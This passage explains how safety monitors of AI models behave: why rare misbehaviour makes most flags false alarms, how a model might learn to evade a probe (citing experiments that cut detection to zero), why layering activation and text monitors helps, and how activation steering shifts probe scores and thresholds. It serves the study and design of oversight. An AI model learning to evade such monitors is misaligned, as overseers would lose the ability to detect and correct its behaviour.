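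When misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even if it seldom flags harmless responses. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 response in 10,000 is misaligned, and that a monitor flags 90% of misaligned responses and 1% of the rest. More than 99% of its flags would be false alarms. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely.

A model might also learn to evade a monitor. Henry cites experiments that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they required access to the probe or control over the model's training. This is a reason to use several kinds of monitor together. An activation monitor can add protection even if it misses a lot, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as a text monitor.

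Steering could interfere with these monitors too. If a probe reads activations along a direction w, steering changes its score by α(w · v), just as it changes the refusal score. A developer who sets the alarm threshold on the unsteered model could get too many alarms or too few. Resetting the threshold on steered activations would correct a constant shift, but not a change in how the model represents the concept the probe is meant to detect.
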